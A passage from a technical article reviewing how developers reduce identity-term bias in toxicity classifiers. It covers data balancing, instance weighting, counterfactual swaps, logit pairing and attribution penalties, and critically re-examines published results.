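| black | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.32 |

The fix succeeded as measured by BPSN AUC. Harmless sentences with "homosexual" outscored toxic sentences without the word 9% of the time, down from 57%. The AEG results are much less encouraging. A value of 0.47 for "gay" means that a harmless sentence with the word still outscored one without it in about 97% of comparisons. The new model scored these sentences below most of the toxic ones but above nearly all the other harmless ones. This change would help a site that deletes comments scoring above a high threshold. But if a site sends the highest-scoring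 comments to moderators first, they would still see harmless comments about gay people before most other harmless comments.

On real comments, the classifier improved mainly where Jigsaw had added data. Most of the added harmless text was in short comments, where the imbalance was worst, and TOXICITY@6 did better than the earlier version for most groups on comments under 100 characters. The two versions differed much less across comments of all lengths, partly because longer comments had shown less bias to begin with. Jigsaw had added no harmless text about black or Asian people, and results for comments about them did not improve.

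Jigsaw may have changed other things between the first version and the sixth, so this is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment. But an unrelated change would be unlikely to produce improvements for the same lengths and groups as the added text. The results for black and Asian people also suggest that the model did not learn a general rule that mentioning a group is harmless. If it had, what it learned about "gay" should have applied to them too.

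### Resampling the comments already collected

Developers can also balance a dataset by discarding some comments and repeating others. Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2019), in *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, did this with Civil Comments, where 14.9% of the comments that mentioned an identity were toxic, compared with 6.8% of the others. They divided the comments into four categories (toxic or harmless, with or without an identity), added some machine-paraphrased template sentences, and drew 50,000 comments from each category.

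Their best network's AUC rose from 0.76 to 0.82, and they concluded that bias had fallen because the false positive rate for comments that mentioned an identity went from 3 times the rate for other comments to 1.8 times. But both rates rose, from 3% to 11% for comments that mentioned an identity and from 1% to 6% for the rest. The gap between them grew from two percentage points to five, and people who mentioned an identity were almost four times as likely as before to have a harmless comment flagged. Both rates probably rose because half of the new training set was toxic, compared with 8% of the original data, while the threshold stayed at 0.5. Dixon and colleagues avoided this problem by matching the toxic share of comments containing each term to the overall toxic share instead of to one half.

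Reichert and colleagues also tested the network on 1,984 tweets by members of the US House of Representatives that mentioned an identity, which they assumed were all harmless. It flagged 6.9% of them, and Perspective flagged 10.3%. The tweets that only their network flagged included good wishes for Ramadan and a message for Transgender Day of Visibility. The researchers blame the training data, in which most mentions of identity were about gender or race and few were about religion or sexuality.

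Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) got a stronger result from resampling in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. They trained BERT, a language model pretrained on books and Wikipedia, to classify Civil Comments, and measured its accuracy on the combination of label and identity where it did worst. Ordinary training gave 61.3%. Cutting every combination to the size of the smallest gave 71.8%, although their counts imply that this discarded about four-fifths of the comments. Keeping all the comments but sampling the rare combinations more often gave 72.0%. A more elaborate method, which concentrates training on the group with the largest errors, gave 69.9%.

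The result depended on identity information. When the team cut the harmless comments to the number of toxic ones and ignored identities, worst-group accuracy dropped to 51.2%. When they chose training settings without identity labels, worst-group accuracy for the two identity-balancing methods fell by 10 to 17 points on average across four datasets. The 72% score is still modest, since the model misclassified more than a quarter of the comments in its worst group.

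### Weighting comments to imitate an unbiased collection

Instance weighting keeps every comment and changes how much each one counts in training. A training algorithm adds up a model's errors on all the comments, as a quantity called the loss, and adjusts the model to reduce it. Zhang and colleagues multiply each comment's loss by a weight:

w = Q(y) / P(y | z)

Here y is a comment's label and z is the identity information in it. P(y | z) is the share of comments with identity information z that have label y, and Q(y) is the share of comments with label y in a hypothetical unbiased dataset. The team set Q(y) to label y's share in the real data.

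A toxic comment containing "gay" gets a weight of 0.096 / 0.574 = 0.17, and a harmless one gets 0.904 / 0.426 = 2.12. Out of 1,000 comments with the word, the 574 toxic ones count as 96 and the 426 harmless ones as 904, so the weighted toxic share is 9.6%, the same as for comments in general.

The justification starts from an imagined collection in which mentioning a group tells you nothing about the label. The real dataset is a biased selection from it, in which a comment's chance of selection depends only on its label and the group it mentions. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the selection leaves the overall frequency of each group unchanged. Bayes' rule then gives

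w = P(selected) / P(selected | y, z),

so comments of a kind that the collectors picked too often count for less, and the weighted loss on the real data equals, on average, the ordinary loss on the imagined collection.

The proof assumes that the toxic comments with "gay" in the dataset are typical of all toxic comments with "gay", and that the same is true of the harmless ones. That is doubtful for Wikipedia, where many of the attacks came from users whom moderators had blocked. Weighting also adds no new examples, so the 270 harmless comments with "gay" count twice as much but contain no new ways of talking about gay people.

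Even so, it did slightly better than the added passages. Zhang and colleagues used Dixon and colleagues' comments and network, and included comment length in z. They got a false positive difference of 4.80, compared with 5.29 with added passages and 7.41 with neither. The false negative difference was 2.49, compared with 3.07 and 3.67. AUC on ordinary comments fell from 0.960 to 0.956.

With a different network trained on Civil Comments, the false positive difference fell from 3.09 to 0.18 with added text and to 0.09 with weighting. These drops are weaker evidence of reduced bias than they appear, because the template sentences had become very easy to classify. The weighted model flagged only 0.1% of the harmless sentences, and a model with so few false positives cannot have large differences between terms. The improvement in false negatives was not statistically significant.

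### How much can balancing fix?

All these methods balance a small set of group mentions. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue in *Competency Problems* that these are too few, because no single word should predict the label in a task that requires understanding language. "Amazing" usually signals praise in a film review, but negation or sarcasm can reverse it. By the same reasoning, a toxicity dataset should balance "idiot" as well as "gay", since "I felt like an idiot" attacks nobody else.

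They also show why collecting more data in the same way does not help. Suppose a word is equally common under both labels, but collection discards a fraction r of the examples that pair it with one of them. The other label's share among the remaining examples with the word is then 1 / (2 − r). If r is one half, the share is two-thirds, and collecting ten times as much data would only give a more precise estimate of that same share. Dixon and colleagues' decision to take text from articles therefore makes sense, because more talk-page comments gathered in the old way would have left "gay" at about 57%.

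Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, reply that balancing every word would not be enough either. In their four-line training set for sentiment, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words appears once under each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still memorise the pairs, and it will then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". Likewise, a toxicity dataset could balance "gay" across labels while some phrase containing the word was still almost always labelled toxic.

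Balancing pairs of words and longer combinations, as well as single words, would remove information a model needs, because meaning depends on how words combine. If "not good" had to be positive as often as negative, a model could never learn what "not" does. Balancing every combination up to the length of the longest text would leave nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt that there is a useful stopping point between too little balancing and too much. They would rather give models more examples of negation, sarcasm and other difficult contexts, and let them decline to answer when unsure.

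Features that accompany a group's name cause similar trouble. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) analysed balancing with weights equivalent to Zhang and colleagues'. In one experiment, a network had to tell whether a handwritten digit was small or large, and the colour of noise in the image indicated the correct answer in most training examples. Balancing the colours raised accuracy in the worst group from 38% to 84%. When the researchers added a cross whose position was also linked to the answer, and balanced only the colours, accuracy in the worst group was only 56%. If comments about gay people often mention marriage, balancing "gay" may likewise leave the classifier treating "marriage" as a sign of toxicity.

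Schrouff and colleagues also tested text, by altering common words in Amazon reviews so that the words correlated with whether readers had found the review helpful. A classifier trained without balancing out this correlation was 65.8% accurate on similar data, and a balanced one was 57.4% accurate on its own balanced data. But on reviews where the altered words were no help in predicting the label, the balanced classifier was slightly more accurate, at 58.3% to 55.8%. So part of the accuracy that balancing seems to lose came from a shortcut that works only on skewed data. The small drop in AUC after weighting may have the same explanation, since the ordinary test comments are as skewed as the training comments.

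The best reply to the broader argument is that developers don't need to balance every word. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) distinguishes whether a word predicts the label from whether replacing it would change the label. If reviewers happen to like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" predict praise in "the pizza was amazing". Replacing "pizza" with "movie" keeps the review positive, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" does not. Only words like "pizza" need balancing, and developers must use their knowledge of the task to find them, because both kinds of word have similar counts. They can then balance "gay" and leave "idiot" alone. Schwartz and Stanovsky make an exception for social biases. They accept that developers have good reason to stop a model from relying on a default assumption in those cases, but they still expect balancing to be incomplete.

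Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, tested a similar distinction on a task where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. They balanced the labels so that neither of two features predicted the answer on its own. The first feature, a pair of exclamation marks, has no bearing on the answer, while the second, the number of words the sentences share, matters in combination with what those words mean. They then trained models on examples with or without the exclamation marks, or with high or low word overlap, and tested them on the opposite group. The exclamation marks hardly affected performance, but models trained on sentences with many shared words did badly on sentences with few.

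In "Our gay neighbours moved in today", the group's name is irrelevant to toxicity, so balancing the labels should help a classifier ignore it. But in "That's so gay", the word is part of the insult. Joshi and colleagues conclude that balanced labels may not be enough for features like this, and that a model also needs more examples of the rare combinations or a larger network to learn them.

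## What does swapping one group name for another achieve?

Swapping group names can make a classifier treat the listed groups almost identically, but it works much better as a penalty during training than as a source of extra training text. A classifier that treats the groups identically may also label harmless sentences about all of them as abusive.

### One comment and its copies

In counterfactual data augmentation, developers copy training comments, replace the group named in each copy with a different one, and add the copies to the training set with their original labels. For example, a program uses a list of identity terms to find "gay" in the harmless comment "My gay neighbour fixed our fence", replaces it with "straight", and adds "My straight neighbour fixed our fence" with the label "harmless". Similarly, the abusive comment "I can't stand gay people" produces the copy "I can't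 stand straight people" with the label "toxic".

Suppose 60 of 100 comments with "gay" are toxic, and 10 of 100 comments with "straight". If a developer adds a swapped copy of every comment, each word appears in 200 comments, of which 70 are toxic, so the choice between the two words no longer helps predict the label. This works only if the developer keeps the originals. *FairLangProc* (2025), a software library for reducing bias in language models, also offers a one-sided version that deletes them. If a developer flipped every comment that way, the 60 toxic comments would contain "straight" instead of "gay".

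Copying comments with the group names swapped gives every group the same toxicity rate in the training data, but it does not match that rate to the one for comments that mention no group. If developers copied each comment containing one of the thirteen terms in the Wikipedia table once for every other term, about 24% of the comments with any given term would be toxic, compared with about 9% of comments with none of the terms. The rate for "gay" would fall from 58%, and the rate for "bisexual" would rise from 3%. Dixon and colleagues instead added passages to bring each term's rate down to the overall rate.

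Park, Shin and Fung (2018), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, were among the first to try swaps on abusive text. They used 18,000 tweets that other researchers had collected by searching for words such as "feminazi". A third of the tweets were sexist. Classifiers trained on this kind of data could label "You are a good woman" as sexist. Park and colleagues swapped male and female words throughout the training tweets, then tested the classifiers on 1,152 template sentences, half with male terms and half with female ones. With two groups of equal size, the false positive equality difference is the gap between their false positive rates.

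For one recurrent network, which reads text word by word, the swaps cut the false positive gap from 25 percentage points to 4 and the false negative gap from 30 points to 4. AUC on ordinary tweets fell from 0.887 to 0.879. The team also tried word vectors (the lists of numbers that represent words inside a network) from which other researchers had removed gender stereotypes. These did not reduce the false positive gap on their own, but together with swaps they brought it below 3 points.

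The swaps did little for the network's ability to detect abuse in the template sentences. Its AUC there rose from 0.633 to 0.657, where guessing would give 0.5. It treated men and women almost equally but barely distinguished "disgusting" from "nice". The poor detection is partly due to the training data, which covered sexism while the templates contained general insults. When the team first trained the network on 60,000 tweets with more varied abuse, AUC on the templates rose to 0.761, and adding swaps raised it only to 0.768.

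### Three ways to use a list of names

Garg and colleagues extended the idea from two genders to a list of 50 identity terms. They used 35 of them in training and held out others to test whether the fixes also worked for unlisted groups. They trained networks on about 160,000 Wikipedia comments and compared three methods.

Blindness replaces every listed term with the placeholder IDENTITY before the classifier sees the text. "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" both become "Some people are IDENTITY", so they must get the same score. Augmentation adds swapped copies of comments to the training data. Counterfactual logit pairing leaves the training comments unchanged and penalizes the network for scoring a comment and its swapped copy differently.

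The penalty applies to the logit, which is the network's raw output before a function squeezes it into a score between 0 and 1. A score f corresponds to the logit g = ln(f / (1 − f)), so 0.5 becomes 0, 0.98 becomes 3.89 and 0.02 becomes −3.89. Training minimises

Σₓ J(f(x), y) + λ Σₓ average over x′ in Φ(x) of |g(x) − g(x′)|.

J is the ordinary loss for comment x with label y, and Φ(x) is again the set of swapped copies. To save computation, the team drew one random copy of each comment instead of averaging over all its copies. The copy needs no label, because J applies only to the original.

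λ sets how heavily training penalizes a difference between the two logits, relative to a wrong score. Suppose "Some people are gay" were a training comment labeled "harmless", and the network gave it a toxicity score of 0.98 and the "straight" version 0.02. The ordinary loss would be 3.9, and the logits would differ by 7.8. The penalty would add 0.4 to the loss with λ at 0.05, and 39 with λ at 5. If both sentences scored 0.14, the ordinary loss would be 0.15 and the penalty would be zero.

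If λ is very large, the network may learn to give every comment the same score, because that reduces the penalty to zero. Huang, Halbe and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness through Data Augmentation Loss Consistency*, saw something similar when they trained a network to tell images of 6 from images of 9. When they gave a large weight to a related penalty, on the absolute difference between two losses, the network performed close to chance.

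### The results on listed names

The table shows Garg and colleagues' results for the 35 training terms. The first three columns give the swap gap, and the last gives the average difference in false positive rates between pairs of terms.

| Method | Harmless forum comments | Harmless templates | Toxic templates | Difference in false positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fix | 0.140 | 0.180 | 0.061 | 0.084 |
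| Blindness | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.039 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.226 | 0.022 | 0.065 |
| Pairing, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.082 | 0.024 | 0.058 |
| Pairing, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.039 |
| Pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.041 |

Pairing almost eliminated the swap gap, even though the forum comments and templates came from outside the training data. Augmentation reduced the gap on forum comments by only 9% and widened it on harmless templates. Under blindness, false positive rates still differed by about 4 percentage points between terms, presumably because of other words in the comments.

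AUC on the ordinary test set stayed between 0.962 and 0.964 for every method. But the thirteen terms in the earlier table appear in only about one Wikipedia comment in forty, so a fix could make a classifier considerably worse on comments about groups without changing the overall AUC much. On comments that named a listed group, the methods that closed the gap also missed more abuse.

The scores for "Some people are gay" and its swapped versions show what kind of equality each method produced:

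| Group named | No fix | Blindness | Augmentation | Pairing, λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.14 |
| Muslim | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Jewish | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| straight | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.14 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the unrepaired classifier flags one of these harmless sentences and the blind one flags all four. Blinding eliminated the swap gap by raising the scores for the other group names much of the way to the original score for "gay". Pairing also raised the score for "straight", but only to 0.14.

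Garg and colleagues found the same contrast when they scored the names alone. The placeholder scored 0.54, while the listed names averaged 0.12 under pairing. Pairing had made the network's internal representations of the names very similar. Their average cosine similarity was 0.87, compared with 0.25 in the unrepaired network (1 means that two vectors point in the same direction). The placeholder may have scored higher because it appears in every comment that mentions a listed group, so the network sees many examples linking it to abuse. Pairing instead makes the representations of 35 separate words more similar, and most of those words had only a weak link to abuse to begin with.

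However, the penalty doesn't require the shared score to be low. Removing the name instead of swapping it addresses this directly. TensorFlow's guide to logit pairing matches "I am a gay man" with "I am a man", so any effect of the mention itself is penalised. The penalty is the squared difference between the two outputs, and the guide uses a list of about 50 words, mostly related to gender. Before the fix, removing these words changed the classifier's decision on about 13% of comments about women and 14% of comments about men. Afterwards, it changed about 1.3% and 1.4%.

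In *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022) tested Perspective on harmless news-site comments that mentioned Islam. Replacing the Muslim terms with Christian ones lowered the toxicity score by 0.08 on average. Having a language model rewrite the comments so that they were no longer about Muslims, often without naming another religion, lowered it by 0.15. The researchers suspect that Perspective treated all mentions of religion as somewhat toxic, which a swap between two religions cannot reveal.

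### Why a penalty does more than copies

Swapped copies influence a network only through their labels, and a network can often get the labels right without changing how much the name affects its score. If "My gay neighbour fixed our fence" and its copy are both harmless, words such as "neighbour" and "fence" may be enough to give both a low score. The word "gay" can then still raise the score sharply in "Some people are gay", where no other word offsets it. The penalty, by contrast, falls only when the name's effect shrinks, because a comment and its swapped copy differ only in the name.

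The push from the label loss also weakens as a score approaches its label. Suppose a harmless comment scores 0.02 and its copy scores 0.20. The usual loss pushes the copy's logit down with a strength equal to its error, 0.20, and this push weakens as the score falls. The penalty on the absolute difference between the two logits pushes with a constant strength of λ until they meet. At λ = 1, that is five times the initial push from the label loss.

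Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization*, proved a related advantage for linear regression, where a model adds up its inputs after multiplying each by a weight. The expected error from estimating the weights is

- with a strict penalty: (d − a)σ² / N
- with copies: (d − a + d′)σ² / N.

Here d is the number of weights, N the number of original examples, σ² the amount of noise in the labels, and a the number of independent ways in which the copies differ from the originals. The extra term d′ lies between 0 and a, depending on the copies. With d = 30, N = 50, σ² = 1 and a = 20, the error is 0.2 with the penalty and between 0.2 and 0.6 with copies.

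For a simple classifier with one weight per word, swaps among 35 names vary the text in 34 independent ways. A strict penalty forces the 35 weights to be equal, which leaves one number to learn. Training on swapped copies still estimates all 35, each with some noise. The proof assumes that a swap never changes the correct label. Where swaps change the label slightly, Yang and colleagues recommend a moderate penalty strength, λ, and in their simulations a well-chosen λ still beat training on copies.

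### How swaps go wrong

Every method so far depends on a program that produces sensible swaps, and simple programs often fail. One common cause is a word with several meanings. Dorner, Peychev and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing*, describe a word list that turns "white house" into "black house". Some developers therefore leave "black" and "white" off their lists, according to Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*. This prevents such errors, but the fix then doesn't cover two of the most common words for race.

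Swaps can also make a sentence ungrammatical, because "her" can correspond to either "him" or "his". Qian and colleagues show a rule-based tool turning "she bent over to kiss her friends cheek" into "he bent over to kiss him friends cheek".

Other sentences need several changes. In Garg and colleagues' example, the Jewish counterpart of "Christians go to church" is "Jews go to temple". Swapping only the group name produces "Jews go to church", which means something different. Blindness, which replaces the group name with a placeholder, doesn't fully hide the group either, because "church" still indicates which one it is.

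Even a grammatical swap can be unnatural. Fryer and colleagues point out that people say "transgender athletes" but rarely "cisgender athletes", because they usually name only the minority. A comment about cisgender athletes still brings transgender people to mind, so it is a poor example of a comment about a different group.

Bad swaps can make a classifier less accurate. In *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2021) used logit pairing with BERT on about 27,000 posts from Gab, a social network with little moderation. They measured F1, which combines the share of flagged posts that are hateful with the share of hateful posts that the classifier flags. F1 was 73.3 without a fix and 70.0 when they paired harmless posts with every possible swap. They then had GPT-2, an early language model, estimate how probable each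 sentence was, and kept only swaps at least as probable as the original. F1 returned to 73.3, and the swap gap on template sentences, measured in logits, fell from 1.99 to 0.87, whereas it had hardly changed without the filter.

The filter is crude. When annotators had to choose the better of two swaps, they agreed with GPT-2 only 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The filter also relies on GPT-2's stereotypes. The team expects GPT-2 to assign a higher probability to a sentence about terrorism when it contains "Muslim" than when it contains most other names, in which case the filter discards the other versions. Discarding them makes sense for a hateful post, but a harmless sentence such as "Muslim leaders condemned terrorism" could lose its swaps for the same reason, leaving the classifier uncorrected on sentences where it may most need correction.

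### Word lists or language models?

A program that uses the whole sentence should avoid many of these mistakes. Qian and colleagues paid 524 people to rewrite passages for a different gender, race or age, and trained a language model on the resulting 98,583 examples. The model could change references to a person throughout a long passage, turning Queen Victoria into King Victor and every "her" into "his". Its rewrites were closer to human rewrites than those of two rule-based tools were. But the examples did not cover religion or sexual orientation, two of the main categories in toxicity research.

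General-purpose language models don't need such a collection, because a developer can tell them which group to write about. But they are not reliably better than word lists. Fryer and colleagues rated rewrites of 200 comments about Islam. They accepted 62% of the rewrites by LaMDA, a Google dialogue model, and 85% of the word-list swaps. The two methods did about equally well on comments about Jewish, transgender and other LGBTQ people. LaMDA's successes included changes that a short list would miss, such as replacing headscarves with yarmulkes when the subject changed from Muslim women to Jewish men.

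More natural sentences also do not guarantee a better classifier. In *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*, Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues (2025) took 2,649 Dutch posts that contained one of 85 group names and used four methods to make copies with different names. The first swapped names within categories such as religion, keeping nouns and adjectives apart. The second tried every name and kept the copies to which GPT-2 assigned a high enough probability. In the other two, a language model supplied the new names, without restriction in one and from the list in the other.

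The language models handled Dutch grammar best, but they also made mistakes. One that followed the list changed the idiom "iemand zwart maken" (literally "to make someone black", meaning to discredit them) into "to make someone white". The one that chose its own replacements swapped a football club's colours for levels of education.

| Training copies | Number of copies | Swap gap, harmless templates | Swap gap, toxic templates | Equalized odds difference |
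|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| Language model, free choice | 15,175 | 0.011 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Language model, from list | 21,562 | 0.001 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| List, filtered by GPT-2 | 49,104 | 0.001 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| List, by category | 20,393 | 0.003 | 0.28 | 0.36 |

The equalized odds difference compares error rates between groups, and lower is better. The filtered list had the lowest difference, the list sorted by category had the highest, and the language models fell in between. The filtered list also produced more than twice as many copies as any other method, which may explain its advantage.

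Bauer and colleagues conclude that the list-based copies produced better classifiers, and in their summary they report an F1 of 0.79 for both list methods and 0.61 for both language models. This difference seems to come from averaging the scores in two different ways. The plain average of their published F1 scores for the four categories of post is between 0.61 and 0.63 for all four methods, and about the same for the classifier trained without copies.

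All four methods nearly eliminated the gap on harmless sentences but roughly doubled or tripled it on toxic ones. Bauer and colleagues suspect that noise from unrealistic copies caused the increase. Another possibility is that the classifiers became less likely to flag anything, since the share of offensive posts they caught fell from 91% to about 80%. Some toxic sentences would then score close to the threshold, where swapping the group name can change the classification.

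Simple swaps also worked well outside toxicity classification. *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems* (2025) compares them with copies written by a language model, on a task where accuracy differed by 7.2 percentage points between male and female examples. Plain gender swaps reduced the difference to 0.7 points and the language model's copies reduced it to 1.9, although the language model's copies gave the best overall accuracy.

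Language models can have identity-term bias themselves, which is a reason to check the copies they write. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) found that changing only the group named altered the verdicts of four current models on 0.9% to 10.5% of hateful test templates.

The best argument for going beyond word lists comes from Dorner and colleagues, who used logit pairing to train classifiers on different kinds of swap, then tested each classifier on the other kinds. One kind came from a list of 50 terms. For another, one network masked the words that revealed which group a comment mentioned, and a second network filled the blanks so that the comment mentioned a different group. Because these networks learned from real comments, they could pick up terms that nobody had listed. The table shows how often each classifier gave both versions of a comment the same label.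 Balanced accuracy is the average of a classifier's accuracy on toxic comments and its accuracy on harmless ones.

| Swaps used in training | Same verdict, list swaps | Same verdict, network swaps | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 76.7% | 88.4% |
| 50-term list | 98.3% | 86.3% | 87.0% |
| Networks | 95.3% | 95.4% | 85.9% |

The classifier trained on list swaps was far less consistent on network swaps than on list swaps, while the one trained on network swaps was about equally consistent on both. But the network-trained classifier also lost 2.5 points of balanced accuracy, about one point more than the list-trained one.

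## Can a model be penalised for relying on group names?

Developers can add a penalty to training that grows whenever a listed group name has a large effect on the model's score. In the best-known experiment, the penalty reduced false positives as much as deleting the names did, and the model missed less hate speech. But a model can avoid the penalty without learning to tell a hostile mention of a group from a friendly one.

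Logit pairing penalises the effect of a name by comparing the model's outputs for a comment and for a copy with the name swapped. Other penalties measure the effect within a single comment, so unnatural swaps don't affect them.

### What deletion costs

The simplest way to stop a model from relying on a group name is to delete the name. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, tried this on posts from Gab. They trained a simple classifier that gives each word a weight, and from the words with the highest weights they picked 25 that refer to groups, including "muslim", "women" and "homosexual". Then they deleted random selections of these. The more words they deleted, the fewer harmless newspaper articles the classifier flagged, but the worse it became at detecting hate speech on Gab. Deleting all 25 lowered F1 from 59.6 to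 53.4.

Deleting group names does this damage because a name is sometimes part of the evidence of whether a comment is abusive. Zhao, Zhang and Hopfgartner (2022), in *Utilizing Subjectivity Level to Mitigate Identity Term Bias in Toxic Comments Classification*, compare "women cannot drive", which can be sexist, with "children cannot drive", which is common sense. The two sentences are identical once "women" and "children" are deleted.

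Blindness, which replaces every listed name with one placeholder, has the same weakness. *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification* (Liu and Avci, 2019) tested it on Wikipedia comments. On template sentences, it removed all differences in error rates between names and raised AUC from 0.885 to 0.930, but on real comments that contained the names, F1 fell from 0.692 to 0.528.

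### Penalising a word's contribution

Liu and Avci's alternative leaves the names in the text and penalises the model for using them. They measured each word's contribution with integrated gradients, a method that starts from an uninformative input, changes it gradually into the real comment, and adds up how much each word moves the score along the way. Training then minimises

L = L′ + λ Σ aᵢ²,

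where L′ is the ordinary loss, aᵢ is the contribution of the i-th listed name in the comment, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

With the penalty, the toxicity score for "I am gay" fell from 0.915 to 0.141, while the score for "I am straight" rose from 0.085 to 0.144. F1 on real comments containing the listed group names was 0.697, almost the same as without the penalty. The network's internal vector for "gay" had been closest to those of swear words, but after training it was closest to that of the blank token used to fill out short comments.

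The method made training 30 times slower. Liu and Avci also acknowledge that it teaches the classifier to ignore a group name even when someone uses it as an insult.

### Sampling and occlusion

Kennedy and colleagues wanted a measure that needed less computation and would work with BERT. One candidate is occlusion, which hides a word and records how much the score changes, but the result depends on the neighbouring words. Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, give the example of "not interesting" in a film review. Hiding "interesting" makes the phrase less negative, so occlusion treats "interesting" as a negative word.

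Their solution, sampling and occlusion, has a language model propose other neighbours for the word, and averages the effect of hiding it across these versions:

φ(w) = average over sampled neighbours of [s(x) − s(x without w)].

Here x is the post with its sampled neighbours, and s(x) is the model's raw output for "hate" minus its raw output for "not hate". Suppose a model gives these values of s:

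| Text | With "gay" | With "gay" hidden | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gay people disgust me | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Gay people taught me | −1.0 | −1.6 | 0.6 |
| Gay people met me | −1.4 | −1.8 | 0.4 |

Plain occlusion of the original post (top row) gives "gay" an importance of 2.0. Much of that comes from combining a group with disgust, which is a good reason to suspect hate. If the other two rows are the sampled versions, φ("gay") is 0.5, which is closer to the effect of the name alone.

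Kennedy and colleagues add the squares of these scores to the loss:

L = L′ + α Σ φ(w)²,

where the sum covers the listed names in the post. With α at 1, the example adds 0.25 to the loss. A penalty on plain occlusion would add 4, and would push the model to ignore a combination that it ought to notice.

The isolation is probably incomplete. In Jin, Wei and colleagues' version, the language model learns from the same texts as the classifier and uses the name when it samples neighbouring words. If posts on Gab usually surround "Muslims" with hostile words, many of the sampled neighbours will be hostile too.

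### Gab posts and newspaper articles

Kennedy and colleagues trained BERT on 24,353 Gab posts, of which 2,027 were hateful, meaning they degraded a group or called for violence against it. They tested it on 1,586 other posts and on 12,500 New York Times articles that contained the listed names. They assumed the articles contained no hate outside quotations, so accuracy on them is the share the model did not flag. The table gives averages and standard deviations over ten training runs.

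| Method | F1 on Gab | Recall on Gab | Times accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 67.9 ± 3.1 | 66.8 ± 7.0 | 77.8 ± 4.8 |
| Deletion | 63.4 ± 3.1 | 60.1 ± 6.6 | 89.8 ± 3.8 |
| Plain occlusion, α = 0.1 | 64.1 ± 3.2 | 69.7 ± 3.6 | 89.4 ± 4.3 |
| Sampling and occlusion, α = 0.1 | 69.5 ± 1.3 | 69.0 ± 3.0 | 83.2 ± 5.0 |
| Sampling and occlusion, α = 1 | 66.7 ± 2.5 | 69.4 ± 3.8 | 90.1 ± 2.6 |

Recall is the share of hateful posts that the model catches. A difference between two averages is unlikely to be due to chance if it is more than about twice its standard error, √((s₁² + s₂²) / 10), where s₁ and s₂ are the two standard deviations.

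By this test, the strong penalty raised Times accuracy over plain BERT by 12.3 points, or about seven standard errors. It matched deletion on the Times articles and beat it on Gab by 3.2 points of F1, or 2.6 standard errors. The results do not show that the penalty makes BERT better at detecting hate speech, because the F1 gain at α = 0.1 is only 1.6 points, or 1.5 standard errors.

The results also leave it uncertain whether the sampling step helps. Penalising plain occlusion with α = 0.1 gave about the same Times accuracy as penalising sampling and occlusion with α = 1, but its F1 was lower by about two standard errors. Plain occlusion tends to produce larger importance scores, so the same α gives a harsher penalty, and it was tested at only one strength.

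With the strong penalty, the model flagged fewer newspaper articles but more harmless Gab posts. Precision, the share of flagged posts that are hateful, fell from 69.9% to 64.3%. Together with the recall figures, this implies that the model wrongly flagged about 143 of the 1,214 harmless Gab posts in the test set, up from about 107 for plain BERT.

The team's rankings of words by importance may help explain why. Training with the penalty moved "muslim" down 1,855 places and brought "traitor", "infection" and "poisoned" into the top 20, which makes sense because people often use such words to dehumanise a group. But it also brought in "alive", "ought" and "stayed", so the model may have replaced one shortcut with several weaker ones.

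### Do the results hold up?

Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, reran the experiment with the original code and concluded that two of the four claims they checked held up. Most of their figures for models trained on Gab were lower than the originals. F1 and accuracy on the Times articles were 60.1 and 70.5 for plain BERT, 57.8 and 84.4 with deletion, and 64.2 and 74.6 with the penalty at 0.1. The penalty scored about four points higher than plain BERT on each measure, a gain similar to the original on the Times articles but within the variation across ten runs. They did not rerun the stronger penalty on Gab, so the most impressive result there remains unchecked.

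Their verdicts do not fit their numbers very well. They say they could not reproduce the penalty's higher recall on Gab compared with deletion, yet they report recall of 66.2% with the penalty and 56.0% with deletion. They also say they reproduced the improvements on posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. But the strong penalty raised Times accuracy for a Stormfront-trained model from 92.3% to 95.4% in the original experiment, while in the rerun accuracy fell from 91.9% to 90.9%.

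A test on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT trained on more text, gives firmer support. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Jin, Barbieri and colleagues, 2020) applied the penalty to this network using half of the Gab data. The false positive equality difference on template sentences fell from 21.5 to 4.8, while F1 on Gab barely changed. Times accuracy rose from 68.6% to 84.1%, and its standard deviation fell from 20 points to 3, so results also varied much less between training runs.

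The penalty seems to have little effect on detection in general. Zhao and colleagues tested it on four datasets, and F1 changed by between −1.3 and +0.7 points.

### Hiding the words that accompany a name

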